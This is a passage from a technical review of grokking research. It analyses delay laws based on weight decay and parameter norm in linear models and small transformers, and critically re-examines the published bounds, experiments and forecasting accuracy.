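These tests compare a deterministic recurrence with formulas that solve it exactly, so a mismatch would have meant a mistake in the algebra or the code. Agreement is not evidence that neural networks behave this way. Kim describes the tests similarly, and ran a separate test on a network learning modular addition. The intervention would be more informative in a network, where rescaling the slow part could change the training predictions, but nobody knows yet whether the predicted shift would still occur.

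### A proof that covers the whole run

Kim's law gives the time a model takes to approach equilibrium but doesn't establish that the model predicts well there. For ridge regression, Xu and colleagues prove that training goes through all three stages of grokking: the model fits its training data early, still predicts badly long afterwards, and eventually predicts well.

The model has m parameters, n training examples and a fixed feature vector for each input. The labels contain no noise and come from a true parameter vector θ_true acting on the same features. Training starts from random parameters with variance ν² and uses plain gradient descent on a loss averaged over the examples. Xu and colleagues fix a small error ε that counts as success, a larger or equal error c that counts as failure, and an acceptable probability δ that the theorem's conclusions don't hold. They also assume that no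 feature vector is longer than b. Beyond that, they need four conditions, each up to a constant factor:

- The number of examples n is at least b⁴‖θ_true‖⁴ ln(1/δ)/ε². Only the final stage needs this.
- The surplus of parameters, m − n, is at least as large as each of ln(1/δ), ‖θ_true‖²/ν² and c/(σ_min ν²), where σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' population covariance. This makes the random starting values in the flat directions large enough to spoil the predictions.
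- Weight decay λ is no larger than ε/‖θ_true‖² or b√ε/‖θ_true‖, so that the model can still fit its data.
- The step size η is below 1/(λ + b²), with no extra constant.

In the first stage, the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks in every fit direction by at least the factor 1 − η(h_min + λ) per step, where h_min is the smallest positive curvature. The equilibrium itself has a training loss of at most λ‖θ_true‖²/2, because it minimises the regularised loss and θ_true is one of its competitors. If V₀ is the squared norm at initialisation, the last step t₁ at which the training loss is still ε or more satisfies

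t₁ ≤ ln(6b²V₀/ε)/(2ηh_min).

The second stage uses the flat part, which after t steps is exactly (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. With high probability, its initial squared length is at least (m − n)ν²/2. As long as the flat part is much longer than θ_true, the parameters must be far from θ_true, and the test error is at least σ_min times that squared distance. The first step t₂ at which the test error is down to c therefore satisfies

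t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ_min) + ‖θ_true‖)²) ] / (4ηλ).

In the third stage, gradient descent converges to the equilibrium, whose norm is at most ‖θ_true‖. If n is large enough, the equilibrium's test error is therefore close to its training error, by a standard bound for linear models of limited norm.

The delay is at least t₂ − t₁. The bound on t₁ doesn't depend on the weight decay λ, while the bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. Both bounds depend only logarithmically on the scale of the initial parameters.

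Xu and colleagues compared the bounds with simulations of the regression described earlier (n = 100, m = 1,000 and a true vector of length 1), with η = 1, λ = 0.0001, Gaussian features of variance 1/m and both error thresholds at 0.01. They varied one quantity at a time, and the measured times followed the predicted trends. For the default values, a version of the bounds adapted to Gaussian features gives roughly t₁ ≤ 1,500 and t₂ ≥ 12,000. Following the flat part directly gives t₂ ≈ 23,000, so the bound is about half the true value.

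In these simulations, a model can "generalise", meaning that its test error falls below the threshold, without learning anything about the rule. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of ‖θ_true‖²/m = 0.001, a tenth of the threshold, so the trained model crosses the threshold once its random starting values have mostly decayed. The trained model's final error is about 0.0009, because 100 examples reveal only a tenth of the squared length of a vector with 1,000 components.

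The theorem has the same weakness whenever all feature directions have equal variance. That variance is at most b²/m, so the zero model's error is at most b²‖θ_true‖²/m. The condition on n requires ε to be larger than b²‖θ_true‖²/√n, and since m exceeds n, the zero model always meets the threshold. The guarantee is more informative when most of the variance is in a few directions and the true rule depends on them, because ε can then be far below the zero model's error.

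Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a small ReLU network and found that the delay depended on λ, n, m and ν² in a qualitatively similar way. The target was the zero function, which weight decay can reach by shrinking the weights, so the experiment tests when the decay happens but not whether the network learns a rule.

### When the minimum-norm endpoint generalises

For small λ, training ends near the minimum-norm interpolator. In a linear model with noiseless labels, this is the projection of θ_true onto the fit directions, so it omits the component of θ_true outside them. It generalises if that component is small or if population inputs rarely vary along it.

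Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study how much the choice of norm matters in regression with Gaussian inputs. They penalise the ℓᵣ norm of the coefficients, which is the r-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power r. For r = 2 this is the ordinary length, which weight decay penalises in a linear model. The r = 1 penalty favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. They use the square root of the usual squared loss, so that any penalty below a critical strength gives an exact fit.

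They then ask how much the test error improves when the training error falls from slightly above zero to exactly zero. For r = 2 without label noise, the ratio of the improvement in test error to the fall in training error tends to zero at the point of exact fit. With noise, the test error gets worse. For sparse targets and r strictly between 1 and 2, an exact fit can have lower test error than an approximate one, even with noisy labels. Kur and colleagues prove that this gain grows as r gets closer to 1 and as the target becomes sparser, provided that there are many more coefficients than examples and the target is sparse enough. At r = 1, the ratio is unbounded without noise at a critical sample size, and it becomes negative with noise.

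Their most extreme example shows how little an exact fit reveals about test error. They blend the ℓ₁ norm with a norm that favours coefficients of equal size, and change the blend gradually. The number of coefficients p grows much faster than the number of examples n, and the target has slightly fewer than n/(2 ln(p/n)) nonzero coefficients. The training error tends to zero on both sides of a critical blend, but the minimum-norm solution recovers the target exactly on one side and has the same test error as the zero model on the other.

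This seems to conflict with the theorem on ridge regression, in which an ordinary ℓ₂ penalty produces a long delay and then a large improvement. Kur and colleagues resolve the conflict by attributing the late improvement in ridge regression to the slow decay of random initial parameters that the training data never affected. Their own analysis compares solutions in which nothing remains of these initial values, and it does not involve training time. The delay law can therefore correctly predict when the test error falls even if the final solution is poor.

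Weight decay can favour a different kind of endpoint in a network than in a linear model. If a coefficient w is the product of two parameters u and v, the smallest value of u² + v² that produces w is 2|w|, so an ℓ₂ penalty on the parameters acts as an ℓ₁ penalty on the coefficient. Kur and colleagues used no weight decay when they trained networks built from such products. They varied the scale of the initial parameters, which shifts the implicit bias of training between ℓ₁-like and ℓ₂-like solutions. The late gains were larger for small initial scales and for sparse targets, as the theory predicts for regression. Transformers trained on modular arithmetic also showed larger late gains when their outputs were scaled down. This fits the pattern, but nobody has identified the representation in which the arithmetic task would be sparse.

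### How a threshold turns a smooth decline into a jump

The exact solutions describe test losses that change smoothly, while the best-known grokking curves show accuracy shooting up. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked out how one leads to the other. They counted a regression output as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance ε. In their model the errors on new inputs follow a normal distribution whose variance is the test loss L, so

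accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L))),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. When L is 100 times the tolerance, the accuracy is 8%. It is 68% when the two are equal and 95% when L is a quarter of the tolerance.

The formula also applies to the two-weight example with the rule x₁ + x₂. With a tolerance of 0.02, it gives:

| Step | Expected squared test error | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
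| 30 | 1.88 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.037 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 0.0050 | 95% |
| 4,000 | 0.0007 | almost 100% |

The test error falls by a factor of about 7 every thousand steps, and nothing special happens to the weights between steps 1,000 and 3,000, yet most of the rise in accuracy happens there. Papers on grokking usually plot training time on a logarithmic axis, which compresses those 2,000 steps into less than half the space between 1,000 and 10,000. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in ridge regression. The test loss declined without a plateau, but a plateau appeared when they plotted the share of predictions within a tolerance of 0.01.

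The delay that Levi and colleagues studied has a different origin from the one in Kim's law. In their main case, there are more examples than parameters and no weight decay, so there are no flat directions at all. Some fit directions are weakly curved, however. An error along such a direction hardly affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. If q is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, the smallest curvature is (1 − √q)². Late in training, the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √q)², and both shrink at a rate of 2η(1 − √q)² per step (their step size is half of η here, because their loss lacks the factor ½). The test loss therefore reaches a given small value later than the training loss by about

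ln(1/(1 − √q)) / (η(1 − √q)²)

steps. This grows without limit as q approaches 1. At q = 0.9, removing 1% of the examples lengthens the delay by about a quarter. The weight-decay law has no such sensitivity, since the amount of data affects only the quantities inside its logarithm and the question of whether the endpoint generalises. The steep dependence on data that Power and colleagues observed is thus hard to explain by the decay of flat directions at a fixed rate.

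Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artefact of the accuracy measure and involves no step from memorising to understanding. The measure affected how the delay changed when they gave the model more outputs. The delay first grew, because training slowed down, and then shrank, because with enough outputs both accuracies were close to 100% soon after the start.

A threshold can explain why accuracy rises abruptly, but not all of the delay. In Power and colleagues' division run, the validation loss rose for a long time before it fell, which no choice of accuracy measure can produce. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows neither this rise nor the structured weights that networks develop on arithmetic tasks.

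## Predicting the delay in transformers from the shrinking parameter norm

Kim's law for linear models tracks the visible flat part of the parameters. Finding that part in a transformer requires computing a large Jacobian and sampling new inputs, whereas the squared norm V is easy to compute at every step. Truong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the delay from V in their March 2026 paper on norm separation, and revised the method in their May paper on first-passage prediction. It isn't obvious that this should work, since V was practically the same before and after training in the two-weight example.

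### From one training step to a delay

Squaring both sides of the update rule gives

V(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)²V(t) − 2η(1 − ηλ) θ(t)·∇L(θ(t)) + η²‖∇L(θ(t))‖².

If the gradient is negligible, the last two terms drop out and every step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)². Let V_mem be the squared norm at memorisation and V⋆ its value when validation accuracy rises. After t steps V is (1 − ηλ)²ᵗV_mem, and setting this equal to V⋆ gives

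delay = ln(V_mem/V⋆) / (−2 ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln(V_mem/V⋆) / (2ηλ).

This is the delay law for linear models, except that it uses the whole parameter vector instead of its visible flat part. The factor 2 appears because V is a squared length.

The main test case in the May paper is a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 parameters that learns addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. V is about 11,800 when the network has memorised its training pairs, and about 2,300 when it gets half of the validation pairs right. The formula gives a delay of about 800 steps, but the network takes around 2,800.

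The law in the March paper is looser. It bounds the time the squared norm takes to fall to V_post, its value after grokking. One bound uses the escape theorem's factor of 1 − ηλ per step, and the other uses (1 − ηλ)². If the gradient noise is small, the time lies between ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) and twice that.

### A correction for AdamW

Both papers test the law on networks trained with AdamW, and there the gradient term is not small. Because AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, a parameter can move by about η per step even when its gradient is tiny. Truong and colleagues don't extend the proof to this case. They fit a straight line to ln V between memorisation and grokking, and define κ as the steepness of that line divided by 2ηλ. The law becomes

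delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V⋆) / (2κηλ).

The median κ was 0.24 across 39 runs of the one-layer transformer. It was 0.21 for a network without attention, and 0.37 and 0.18 for two versions of a two-layer transformer that differ mainly in layer normalisation (a rescaling of the network's activations) and bias terms. Nobody has derived κ from AdamW's settings, so estimating it for a new architecture, like estimating V⋆, requires runs that have already grokked.

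A κ of 0.24 means that V shrinks at a rate of 0.48ηλ per step. The March paper gives 1.41ηλ for a similar network, about three times as fast. Most of this difference comes from the choice of curve. In March, Truong and colleagues fitted V = V∞ + A e^(−rt), where the asymptote V∞ is free to take any value. For such a curve, ln V falls at the rate

r(1 − V∞/V).

ln V falls at a rate of 0.9r when V is ten times its asymptote, but at only 0.5r when V is twice its asymptote. A straight line fitted to ln V averages over these slopes, so it always gives a rate lower than r, and the estimate drops further as the run continues.

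Truong and colleagues made both kinds of fit in May:

| Network | Straight line through ln V | Free asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, March | – | 1.41ηλ |
| One-layer transformer, May | 0.48ηλ | 1.10ηλ |
| Two-layer transformer without layer normalisation, May | 0.74ηλ | 1.34ηλ |
| Network without attention, May | 0.42ηλ | 1.72ηλ |

The network without attention has the lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. It approaches its asymptote early, so the straight-line fit averages over a long flat stretch.

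The free asymptote is also the better choice in theory. In a linear model, V levels off at ‖θ_fit‖², and its distance from that value decays at rate 2ηλ. AdamW gives a second reason to expect a nonzero floor, because its steps keep perturbing the parameters even when there is little left to learn. Truong and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work that this floor is about η/(2λ) per parameter. For 220,000 parameters that gives 110, but V levelled off near 470, so most of the remaining norm must have another cause.

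Every rate in the table is below 2ηλ, the value for pure shrinkage. V is a square, so it should shrink twice as fast as the parameters, which shrink at ηλ. The measured rate of 1.41ηλ therefore means that AdamW slowed the contraction by about 30%. In March, Truong and colleagues described this rate as an acceleration because they compared it with ηλ. An experiment in their May paper suggests why AdamW slowed the contraction. When they switched off weight decay at memorisation, V grew, so the gradient steps were pushing the norm up.

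### How well the March formula fits

The March paper covers 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on a parity task. For addition and multiplication, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW, usually on half of all pairs and in batches of 512. They compared the delay with ln(V_mem/V_post)/r, where r is the rate from the free-asymptote fit.

This mixes two models. The logarithm is right for a norm that decays to zero, but the fitted curve levels off at roughly V_post, so it never crosses that value. With V_mem = 3,900 and an asymptote of 300, typical values for addition modulo 97, the formula gives the time at which V has fallen to about 580.

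For ten random seeds at modulus 97, the formula gave 1,251 steps on average and the measured delay was 1,000. (All the recorded times are multiples of 200 steps, so each measured delay is only accurate to about a fifth.)

The paper's correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delay comes from 49 of the 293 runs, seven at each of seven moduli. From modulus 53 to modulus 127, the average measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, and the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004. This shared decline is enough for a high correlation, even though the measured delay shrank by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by a factor of 1.7. Truong and colleagues report a slope of 1.08 for measured against predicted delay, close to the ideal of 1, but a line through the seven averages in their table has a slope of about 2.2.

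Increasing the modulus across this range also increases the number of training pairs, from about 1,400 to 8,100. More data shortened the delay in the original experiments by Power and colleagues as well, so the sweep can't show that the norm ratio is responsible for the change in delay.

The formula is less accurate for multiplication than for addition. At modulus 97 the delay for multiplication was 3,320 steps, over three times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm at memorisation, but with the norms and rate they measured, the formula gives only about 2,050 steps. It gives about the same at modulus 53, where the delay was 4,280 steps. The formula therefore overestimates the delay for addition at modulus 97 but underestimates it for multiplication, by as much as half.

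All 40 runs with weight decay λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked, and the delay grew from about 1,000 steps at λ = 1 to about 12,000 at λ = 0.1. If the law is right, the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the log norm ratio should be the same at every λ. It ranged from 434 to 625, in decent agreement with the value of 1/(2η) = 500 that pure shrinkage predicts.

None of the 20 runs with λ = 0.01 or 0.001 grokked, but they were too short to show whether the network would have grokked later. The runs stopped after 15,000 steps, whereas 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and a million at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01, V had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877 by then, almost exactly the fall expected from a contraction rate of 1.41ηλ. The runs therefore do not establish Truong and colleagues' conclusion that such weak decay leaves no gap in norm for the network to cross.

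At the other end of the sweep, only 3 of 10 runs grokked at λ = 2, after more than 40,000 steps on average. In the May experiments, all three transformers with λ = 2 grokked, typically by step 1,400. The May runs used 40% of the pairs for training and processed the whole training set at every step instead of in batches. The point at which weight decay becomes too strong evidently depends on such details.

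Under the law, the delay is also proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size. For its step-size sweep, the March paper reports grokking times rather than delays. If memorisation time also scales as 1/η, the grokking time multiplied by η should be roughly constant, but it rose from 1.68 at η = 0.002 to 10.04 at η = 0.0001. Truong and colleagues fit a straight line in 1/η that explains 92% of the variance, but at η = 0.002 it predicts a negative grokking time, about −5,400 steps. They suggest that the norm ratio may depend on η. For a change in the norm ratio alone to produce the sixfold rise, a log ratio of 2.3 would have to grow to about 14, which means a norm ratio of about a million.

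In the May experiments, the same product stayed between about 3.0 and 3.6 over the same twentyfold range of η. So the proportionality can hold very well, and the batches used in the March experiments may partly explain why it failed there.

**Forecasting single runs.** The March paper also gives a recipe for forecasting the delay during training, which is to fit the free-asymptote curve to V over the first 50–100 steps after memorisation and put the results into the formula. Over 60 seeds with identical settings, the mean error was 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 forecasts were too long. The delays had a standard deviation of only about 19%, so if they were roughly normally distributed, guessing the average delay every time would give a mean error of about 15%. Unlike that guess, the recipe requires no earlier run that has grokked. But its error is mostly a constant bias, and the published figures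 don't show whether it can distinguish slow seeds from fast ones.

### Calibrated forecasts

In May, Truong and colleagues separated calibration from prediction. They took κ = 0.252 and V⋆ = 2,501 from ten runs at η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97, and kept both values fixed. For every other run they measured only V at memorisation and then forecast the delay. The paper gives cumulative mean errors of 17.7% for 26 runs, 18.0% for 34 and 23.3% for 46. Splitting these into separate groups makes them easier to judge:

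| What differs from the calibration runs | Runs | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Step size or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% |
| Weight decay, in a network without attention | 8 | 19% |
| Modulus | 12 | 38% |
| All of these | 46 | 23.3% |

The first result is impressive. The delays in this group span a factor of 41, and repeated runs with the same settings differ by about 20%, so a forecast made without knowing the seed could hardly be much more accurate.

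It is less clear how much the norm ratio contributes to the accuracy of the forecasts. The product ηλ varies by a factor of about 20 across these runs. When Truong and colleagues regressed the delay on each quantity separately, it was proportional to η to the power −1.02 and to λ to the power −1.26, against −1 for both in the law. The law requires an exponent of +1 for the log norm ratio, but the regression, which used V_post instead of V⋆, gave −0.91 and explained 8% of the variance. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore seems to depend more on ηλ than on the norm ratio.

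The second group is not a clean test of transfer to a new architecture, because four of the ten calibration runs, which set the constants, used the attention-free network.

The errors are large for new moduli because V⋆ varies from about 1,200 at modulus 53 to about 3,300 at modulus 113. At modulus 53, the mean error is 70%. Truong and colleagues suggest calibrating the ratio V⋆/V_mem instead, because it is steadier, at about 0.195 for the one-layer transformer. But if the ratio were constant, its logarithm would be too, and the predicted delay would be a fixed number divided by κηλ, with no dependence on the norm. At the same η and λ, the network grokked at about step 8,100 for modulus 53 and step 2,600 for modulus 113. To explain that difference, κ would have to change by a factor of about three, but its measured values across moduli differ by less than a factor of two.

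The forecast also uses two different accuracy thresholds. V⋆ is the squared norm at 50% validation accuracy, but the delay runs until 99%. With the free-asymptote rate of 1.10ηλ and a floor of 470, V would fall from 11,800 to 2,501 in about 1,600 steps. With the log-linear rate, it would take about 3,100 steps, which is close to when the network reaches 99%. The low value of κ therefore seems to compensate for the earlier threshold. This is legitimate in a calibrated formula, but it means κ doesn't measure only how fast AdamW shrinks the norm.

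### The change of direction

Multiplying all parameters by the same factor often leaves a classifier's answers unchanged. If the network's outputs scale with a power of that factor, all the scores change by the same proportion, so the highest stays the highest. This complicates the derivation of the norm law. Without a gradient, the parameter vector would shrink towards zero without changing direction, so such a network would never grok. The gradient must therefore matter during the delay, at least by changing the vector's direction.

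The main theorem in the May paper puts a number on the required turn. It replaces the network with its tangent model at memorisation and splits later parameters into a component along θ_mem, the parameter vector at memorisation, and a perpendicular component of length b. Suppose a wrong answer leads the correct one by m on some validation example. If G is the largest gradient of any output, moving by b changes each score by at most bG, and can reduce the lead by at most 2bG. To correct enough examples, the network has to overcome some typical lead M, so b must be at least M/(2G). The norm has not grown since memorisation, which turns this into a condition on the angle α between the current parameters and θ_mem:

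sin α ≥ (M − 2ε) / (2G√V_mem),

where ε covers the errors of the tangent model and of the scaling assumption. According to the theorem, a positive delay requires both this turn and a fall in the norm.

Truong and colleagues estimate M at about 800, G at about 11 and √V_mem at about 109. Neglecting ε, they put the right-hand side at 0.73, which corresponds to 47° and agrees with the angle they observed when validation accuracy reached 50%. But these estimates give 800/(22 × 109) = 0.33, or an angle of about 19°.

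The error term is a bigger problem. The paper's worst-case estimate of it for the tangent model is 1,450, which is larger than M. This makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem requires no turn at all. The proof also compares b with the lead at memorisation, even though the scaling argument implies that the lead shrinks along with the norm. Correcting this would lower the required angle further. These problems leave only the qualitative conclusion that a network with this scaling property has to turn before it can generalise.

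The successful forecast of the angle doesn't depend on these estimates. Truong and colleagues treated M/(2G) as a single unknown constant and inferred it from the angle observed at modulus 89. For modulus 97 this gave 47.2°, and they observed 47.8°. Assuming the same angle at both moduli would have given 49.5°, which is also well within the spread between seeds. A longer extrapolation, from an angle of 73.4° at modulus 53, is more convincing. It gave 43.5° at modulus 113, and they observed 44.3°. Over the five moduli they tried, √V_mem sin α hardly varied. This looks like a real regularity, but the theorem gives only a lower bound and doesn't explain why the angle should take a fixed value.

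They also report that all 36 runs in a wider sweep passed their threshold angle before grokking. This was close to guaranteed, because they defined the threshold as the angle at 50% accuracy and grokking as reaching 99% accuracy.

### Interfering with the norm

The strongest evidence that the norm matters comes from experiments that change it. Truong and colleagues trained four groups of three networks and intervened in three of the groups at memorisation:

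| Intervention at memorisation | Networks that grokked | Final angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | about 75–80° |
| Multiply all parameters by 0.9 | 3 of 3 | about 75–80° |
| Hold V fixed by rescaling after every step | 0 of 3 | 13° |
| Switch off weight decay | 0 of 3 | 10° |

They trained the six networks in the last two groups for 30,000 steps, about ten times the normal grokking time, and concluded that a shrinking norm is necessary for grokking.

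The second group tests the formula directly. Multiplying the parameters by 0.9 lowers V by 19%, which should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The median change was +80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. With only three networks, this is weak evidence against the formula. Truong and colleagues attribute the result to the angle of the parameter vector, which rescaling doesn't change. Elsewhere they give conflicting accounts of which process sets the delay. They call the shrinking norm the slower, limiting process when they discuss the interventions, but say the delay is limited by direction when they discuss the wider sweep. Their measurements support the second account, because the norm settled about four times faster than the angle.

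A month later, a paper with the same lead author changed the conclusion about necessity by showing that holding the norm high slows grokking but doesn't prevent it. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) again found that freely training networks generalise at a characteristic norm. When they held the norm at various multiples ρ of that value, the networks still grokked, but the delay grew as e^(7.5ρ), with nearly the same exponent at four moduli. Raising the held norm by a tenth of the characteristic value therefore roughly doubled the delay.

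This could explain the earlier failures. In the May experiments, the norm at memorisation was about 2.3 times the norm at the transition. If the exponential law held that far, holding the norm at its memorisation value would make the delay more than 10,000 times longer than at ρ = 1, and 30,000 steps would be far too few. That is a long extrapolation, since the norms in the June experiments changed the delay by a factor of only about 19. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) also found that layer normalisation at the end of the network stops the delay from depending on the norm, because the size of the weights then no longer affects the outputs.

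The norm may therefore act mainly through the size of the outputs. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested this by holding the norm fixed and varying only the temperature, a number that divides the outputs before the network turns them into probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, varying the temperature alone produced the same range of delays as varying the norm had. After accounting for output scale, the norm explained only another 1–2% of the variation. V would then be a stand-in for output scale in these networks, which would also help explain why V⋆ and κ don't carry over well from one architecture to another.

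### Cases without a delay

Truong and colleagues also claim to predict when grokking will not happen. According to their March theorem, a delay requires V_mem to be larger than V_post. They assume in the proof that V can only shrink after memorisation (apart from noise), and the conclusion follows almost immediately.

They tested it on sparse parity, where the network must predict whether three particular bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. In all 15 runs, a small network without attention generalised as soon as it fitted its training data, or slightly before. Its squared norm then grew to between 1.6 and 2 times its value at memorisation. This fits the claim that there is no delay unless the norm falls. But because V grew, the assumption behind the proof did not hold, so the theorem does not apply to these runs. The May paper repeats the experiment with three runs and more cautiously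 calls it a consistency check. The training set may also have been large enough for the network to find the rule at once, as happens in modular arithmetic with enough data.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the optimiser they derived the law for, produced no grokking either. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it did not memorise the training data in any of the March runs. Weight decay overwhelmed the gradient from the start, and V fell to almost zero. Three more runs in May reached at most 1.9% training accuracy, where guessing gives about 1%. AdamW memorised and then grokked at the same settings because it enlarges small gradients, so the decay does not overwhelm them.

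Neither paper tests SGD at a weaker weight decay, where it could memorise, so all the evidence for the law comes from an optimiser that the derivation doesn't cover. The SGD runs also suggest that at λ = 1 the ordinary loss gradient is too weak to keep these networks' weights from shrinking to zero, at least from a normal starting point. If so, the networks that grokked were not near the balance of gradient and weight decay that the linear equations describe, and AdamW's rescaling kept their weights in place.

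### What the two papers leave to nonlinear analysis

Both papers use measured norms. Truong and colleagues try to prove that memorising solutions have larger norms than generalising ones, but their proof shows only that the ratio of the memorising norm to the generalising norm exceeds some positive constant, not that this constant is larger than 1. The measured ratios in their modulus sweep run from 7.5 to 28.5. A theory that predicted V⋆ or V_post from the task and the architecture would have to describe the generalising solution itself, which the network's state at memorisation doesn't reveal.

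The March derivation also relies on the network staying approximately linear, under a width condition that the networks in the experiments don't meet. Truong and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because exponential curves fit V well. But weight decay shrinks parameters exponentially in any network, linear or not, so a good fit to V is weak evidence about the outputs. The tangent model also has to remain accurate over a large distance. By the time half the validation answers are correct, the parameters have moved from the memorised solution by about three-quarters of their original length. In May, Truong and colleagues list the full nonlinear analysis as open, along with the derivation of κ and any test outside small algorithmic tasks.

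In 9 of the May paper's 29 runs of the two-layer transformer without layer normalisation, V fell to about half its usual final value and then grew back by a factor of two to five. All 29 networks reached 95% validation accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240, but some of these nine didn't reach 99% until after step 40,000. The norm law, calibrated on the other 20 runs, predicted when the nine would reach 95%, with a mean error of 15.5%. It can't predict the further delay before 99%, because it assumes the norm only shrinks.

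## The assumption of small gradients

After a network has fitted its training data, the loss gradient is small, but it can safely be dropped from the equations only if it is small compared with weight decay. This doesn't follow from the gradient being a small number or from its moving the weights very little per update. In the two-weight example, the gradient has length 0.014 once the fast phase is over. With η = 0.1, it moves the weights by only 0.0014 per step, but weight decay moves them the same distance the opposite way in the fit direction.

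### What the condition requires

In their May paper, Truong and colleagues assume that

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≤ cηλ‖θ‖, with c < 1,

at every step of the delay. As evidence, they report that at memorisation the gradient had length 0.05 and ηλ‖θ‖ was about 0.1. They describe the condition as equivalent to the gradient being small beside weight decay.

The condition is much stricter than that, because the update multiplies the gradient by η, and ηλ‖θ‖ already contains that factor. The equivalent comparison is between ‖∇L‖, which is 0.05, and λ‖θ‖, which is 109. At η = 0.001, the condition limits the gradient's contribution to the update to less than a thousandth of weight decay's. V must then shrink at a rate within about 0.1% of 2ηλ.

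The balance derived earlier, in which the gradient equals −λθ_fit, rarely allows this. Substituting it into the condition gives

‖θ_fit‖ ≤ cη‖θ‖.

At a step size of η = 0.001, the fit part must be less than a thousandth as long as θ and contribute less than a millionth of V. The regression by Xu and colleagues could fail this test because its fit part can be a thirtieth as long as θ, even though −2λV was an excellent approximation for it.

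The conclusion holds under a much weaker condition than the assumption. In the balance, V shrinks at 2ηλ times the share of V that lies in flat directions, so the predicted rate is right to within 10% as long as the fit part holds no more than 10% of V. It is unknown whether transformers meet even this weaker condition. The main transformer in the May paper has about 220,000 parameters, but its 3,763 training pairs have 97 outputs each, or about 365,000 in total. Counting equations therefore no longer guarantees any flat directions, and the fit part could be nearly all of θ.

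In the March paper, Truong and colleagues also argue that small gradients after memorisation help to keep the network close to linear in its parameters. But the gradient of the loss does not limit the curvature of the network's outputs. For f(w) = w² with label 1, the gradient of the loss is zero at w = 1, while the second derivative of f is 2, the same as everywhere else.

### Why the loss has to push back

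Suppose that multiplying all parameters by a factor a multiplies every output by aᴰ, so that f(x; aθ) = aᴰf(x; θ). Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives Euler's identity,

J(x)θ = D f(x; θ).

A step of weight decay alone subtracts ηλθ from the parameters, so to first order it shrinks every output by the fraction Dηλ. With squared loss and nonzero labels, this shrinkage immediately creates training error, and the gradient then opposes the decay. The shrinkage adds no training error only if all the labels are zero, as in the ReLU experiment by Xu and colleagues.

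Euler's identity also sets a minimum length for the fit part. Suppose the correct answer on a training example leads a wrong one by m. The gradient of this lead with respect to the parameters is a combination of rows of the Jacobian, so it lies in the fit directions. If no single output has a gradient longer than G, the gradient of the lead is at most 2G long, and therefore

‖θ_fit‖ ≥ Dm/(2G).

For their main transformer, Truong and colleagues take D to be about 1 and estimate G at about 11 on validation inputs. In the balance, their condition then limits ‖θ_fit‖ to 0.11. If G is similar on training inputs, the logit of a correct answer could not exceed that of any wrong answer by more than 2.4. Since there are 96 wrong answers, the network could not give any correct training answer a probability above about 10%.

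A network that has confidently fitted its data can therefore satisfy the condition before the balance forms, but not afterwards. The measurement at memorisation is consistent with this, because it covers only the start of the delay.

The estimates also raise doubts about the scaling assumption. With D = 1, Euler's identity limits every output to G‖θ‖, or about 1,200, but the same paper's estimate for typical outputs is around 10,000. Either one of these figures is wrong or the network doesn't scale as assumed.

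### AdamW takes large steps along small gradients

For plain gradient descent, a small gradient at least means a small gradient step. AdamW breaks this link. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates the parameter by

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t) − η m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a parameter's gradient stays at 10⁻⁶, then m = 10⁻⁶ and √v = 10⁻⁶, and the parameter moves by 0.99η per step. It would move by almost the same amount if the gradient were a million times larger.

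In the May runs, a gradient of length 0.05 spread over 220,000 parameters is roughly 0.0001 per parameter, or 10,000 times ε. If these gradients kept their signs, AdamW would move every parameter by nearly η and the whole vector by about 470η, whereas weight decay moves it by 109η. The gradient could therefore contribute four times as much as weight decay, even though the small-gradient condition holds with c at about one half. If the gradients change sign often, they partly cancel in the running average, and the steps are smaller.

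Truong and colleagues concede that AdamW does not satisfy their condition. It has its own balance between gradient and decay. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derive it by asking when a parameter stops moving. The running averages then settle at m = g and √v = |g|, where g is the parameter's gradient, and the update vanishes if

g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ.

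Solving for the size of the gradient gives |g| = ελ|θ|/(1 − λ|θ|). In the May transformer, the root-mean-square parameter at memorisation was about 0.23. With λ = 1, holding a parameter of that size in place takes a gradient of 0.23 under plain gradient descent, but only 3 × 10⁻⁹ under AdamW. Even an extremely small gradient is therefore not evidence that weight decay acts alone under AdamW.

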